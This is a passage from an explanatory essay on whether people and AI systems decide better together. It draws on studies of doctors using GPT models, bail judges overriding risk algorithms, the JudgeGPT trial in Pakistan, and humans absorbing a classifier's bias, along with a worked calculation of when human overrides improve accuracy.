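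The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, pairs outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI did better, pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, and together they reached 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

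Few of those systems were language models. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to gather 420 papers on generative AI, and found the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two was better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies never tested the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed. The review also included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to cover older models.

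Trials with doctors fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials published from 2024 to 2026. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the other two, AI help improved doctors' scores, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

A newer model improved doctors' treatment plans, but they still scored below those of leading models working alone. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated), 101 American doctors each wrote plans for six cases that called for a specialist's advice: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. When using GPT-5.4, the doctors exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average and often left out its good suggestions. Adding all its suggestions to their own plans would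 have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's.

The scoring may exaggerate what the doctors missed. Plans lost points for omissions, many of them in counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might do without writing down. The doctors also clearly had useful knowledge that GPT-5.4 lacked, because their plans combined with its suggestions scored higher than GPT-5.4 alone.

### When does an override help?

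Suppose a model is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and a doctor in 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, both are right in 56 and both are wrong in six. They disagree on the other 38, of which the model is right in 24 and the doctor in 14. Let k be the share of those 14 cases in which the doctor overrides the model, and j the share of the 24 in which the doctor does so. Then

correct decisions = 80 + 14k − 24j

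Overriding helps only if 14k is greater than 24j, which means that k must be more than 1.7 times j. For a model with accuracy m and a person with accuracy p, the condition is

k / j > [m / (1 − m)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

The table compares this model with one that is right 95% of the time. The doctor's own accuracy stays at 70%.

| The doctor overrides the model in | Pair's accuracy, 80% model | Pair's accuracy, 95% model |
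|---|---|---|
| No disagreements | 80% | 95% |
| 20% of disagreements, at random | 78% | 90% |
| 80% of those where the doctor is right, 30% of the rest | 84% | 89% |
| All disagreements | 70% | 70% |

A doctor who can't tell which disagreements the model is right about should follow it. The doctor in the third row can tell fairly well, and her overrides add four points to the weaker model's accuracy. With the better model, overriding with the same skill lowers accuracy by six points, because k would have to be about eight times j to break even. A hospital that buys a better model may therefore need to tell its doctors to override it less often, even if their judgment is as good as before.

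People and the AI together judged only 69% of the hotel reviews correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them was right on about 88% of the reviews, which shows how much accuracy a pair can lose by choosing the wrong answer when they disagree.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail judges in one large American city see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and may override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that the judges did so in 18% of cases, overriding about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

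Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge's preference for releasing more people wouldn't be mistaken for bad prediction. Like the earlier bail study, their study relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance.

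The other 10% of judges, whom Sunstein cites, beat the algorithm, apparently by considering facts it didn't use. They had similar experience and political affiliations to their colleagues, so a court couldn't have picked them out by seniority, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They used the algorithm's data in much the same way as the other judges, but in a survey about setting bail, they gave more weight to mental health, drug or alcohol problems, and the defendant's ability to pay. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

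The less accurate judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct. This is the kind of harmful bias that would support the case for AI judgment, but the more accurate judges were less prone to it.

These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so their advantage did not come from seeing the defendant in person. A developer could add some of the same facts to the algorithm, which might remove the advantage. Until then, Kahneman's rule would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. A court could instead score every judge's overrides, as Meehl proposed for clinicians, and let only the judges who override successfully continue to do so.

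Judges may also follow an algorithm for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of lenient bail made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge might expect less blame for a release that the algorithm had advised. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain, then soon went back to normal, while misconduct hardly changed.

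### Too little trust and too much

People have a fair reason to trust a model less after watching it make a mistake, but they can end up choosing a person who makes more mistakes. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which participants chose whether to stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even when they had also watched it beat the person.

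Other people accept answers they would have recognised as wrong on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Users would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong this often, so the experiment is better evidence about new users than about daily practice.

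Showing the model's reasons doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. But the studies in *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. Both could be true if explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right, since they would then help when the model is usually right and hurt when it is often wrong.

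Doctors don't always copy what a chatbot writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a program could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. But the notes would have been just as hard to distinguish if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

In a study of difficult hormone disorders, doctors who saw an AI system's diagnoses corrected some of their own mistakes, but also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested a system called PULSE that was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists. Five of these specialists then reconsidered their diagnoses after seeing PULSE's. When PULSE disagreed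 with a wrong first diagnosis, they corrected it 35% to 47% of the time, depending on the doctor.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

A large trial in Pakistan tested whether training helps judges use a model well. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches Pakistani judgments and laws before it answers. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, into three groups:

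| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and specific training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work |
| Access and general training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| General training only | 182 | No | Technology and law |

Judges with specific training logged in to JudgeGPT about 56 times on average, and those with access and general training about ten times. The specific training also led judges to make more requests to improve or summarise text and ask fewer open legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to catch. Still, in about a fifth of all prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT for substantive work, such as assessing what the right decision was or writing the reasoning.

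Courts also resolved more cases. Official records cover districts rather than individual judges, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges who had received access and specific training in early 2024. They estimate that giving both to a fifth of a district's judges increased the cases it resolved by 1,848 a year, or 6.3%. If those judges produced the whole increase, each resolved roughly 30% more cases, which seems a lot for a tool they opened about 60 times in 40 weeks. The comparison also can't separate the chatbot's effect from the training's, and it doesn't use the group without access, whose training began only in 2025.

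Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise, as they could have if the faster decisions were worse. It will take years to learn how many decisions higher courts reverse. The researchers also had a GPT model compare judgments each judge wrote before and after the course. It chose the later one as better about 59% of the time for judges with specific training and 42% for those without access. Models tend to rate AI writing higher, and the trained judges' later texts contained more of it. However, two Pakistani lawyers who compared some of the same pairs agreed with the model's choices about as often as with each other's.

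The trial gives fairly good evidence that training makes judges use a model more, and weaker evidence that the training speeds up courts. It did not test JudgeGPT alone or measure whether judges reached the right result, so it can't show whether a judge with a model decides better than either would alone.

### When people learn a machine's bias

Working with a model can also change how people judge on their own. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

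The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. Suppose people answer at random but choose "more sad" 53% of the time. A program that answers at random in the same proportions will match them 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of the time. One that always answers "more sad" will match them 53% of the time, so training rewards the more extreme bias. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random answers of this kind, it answered "more sad" every time. When they trained it on answers that were correct apart from the same small bias, its bias stayed at 3 points.

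A new group of people then worked with the biased program. They gave their own answer, saw the program's, and could then change theirs. Over 300 rounds, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from about 50% to 61%. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. The increase was smaller when participants thought the program was a person, so part of the effect came from their respect for AI. An accurate program improved people's judgments.

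The program was much simpler than a language model, and judging faces seen briefly is very different from judging a court case. But if the same thing happens with a model's advice, people will become worse at catching its mistakes. The doctor who overrides in 80% of the disagreements where she is right and 30% of the others raises the accuracy of an 80% model to 84%. If she is still right 70% of the time but now shares more of the model's errors, so that both are wrong in 15 cases out of 100 instead of six, she is right in only five of their disagreements and the model in 15. With the same override rates, the pair's accuracy is then 79.5%, slightly below the model's alone. Asking her to write down her own answer before she sees the model's may not prevent this, since the people in the experiment did so every time.
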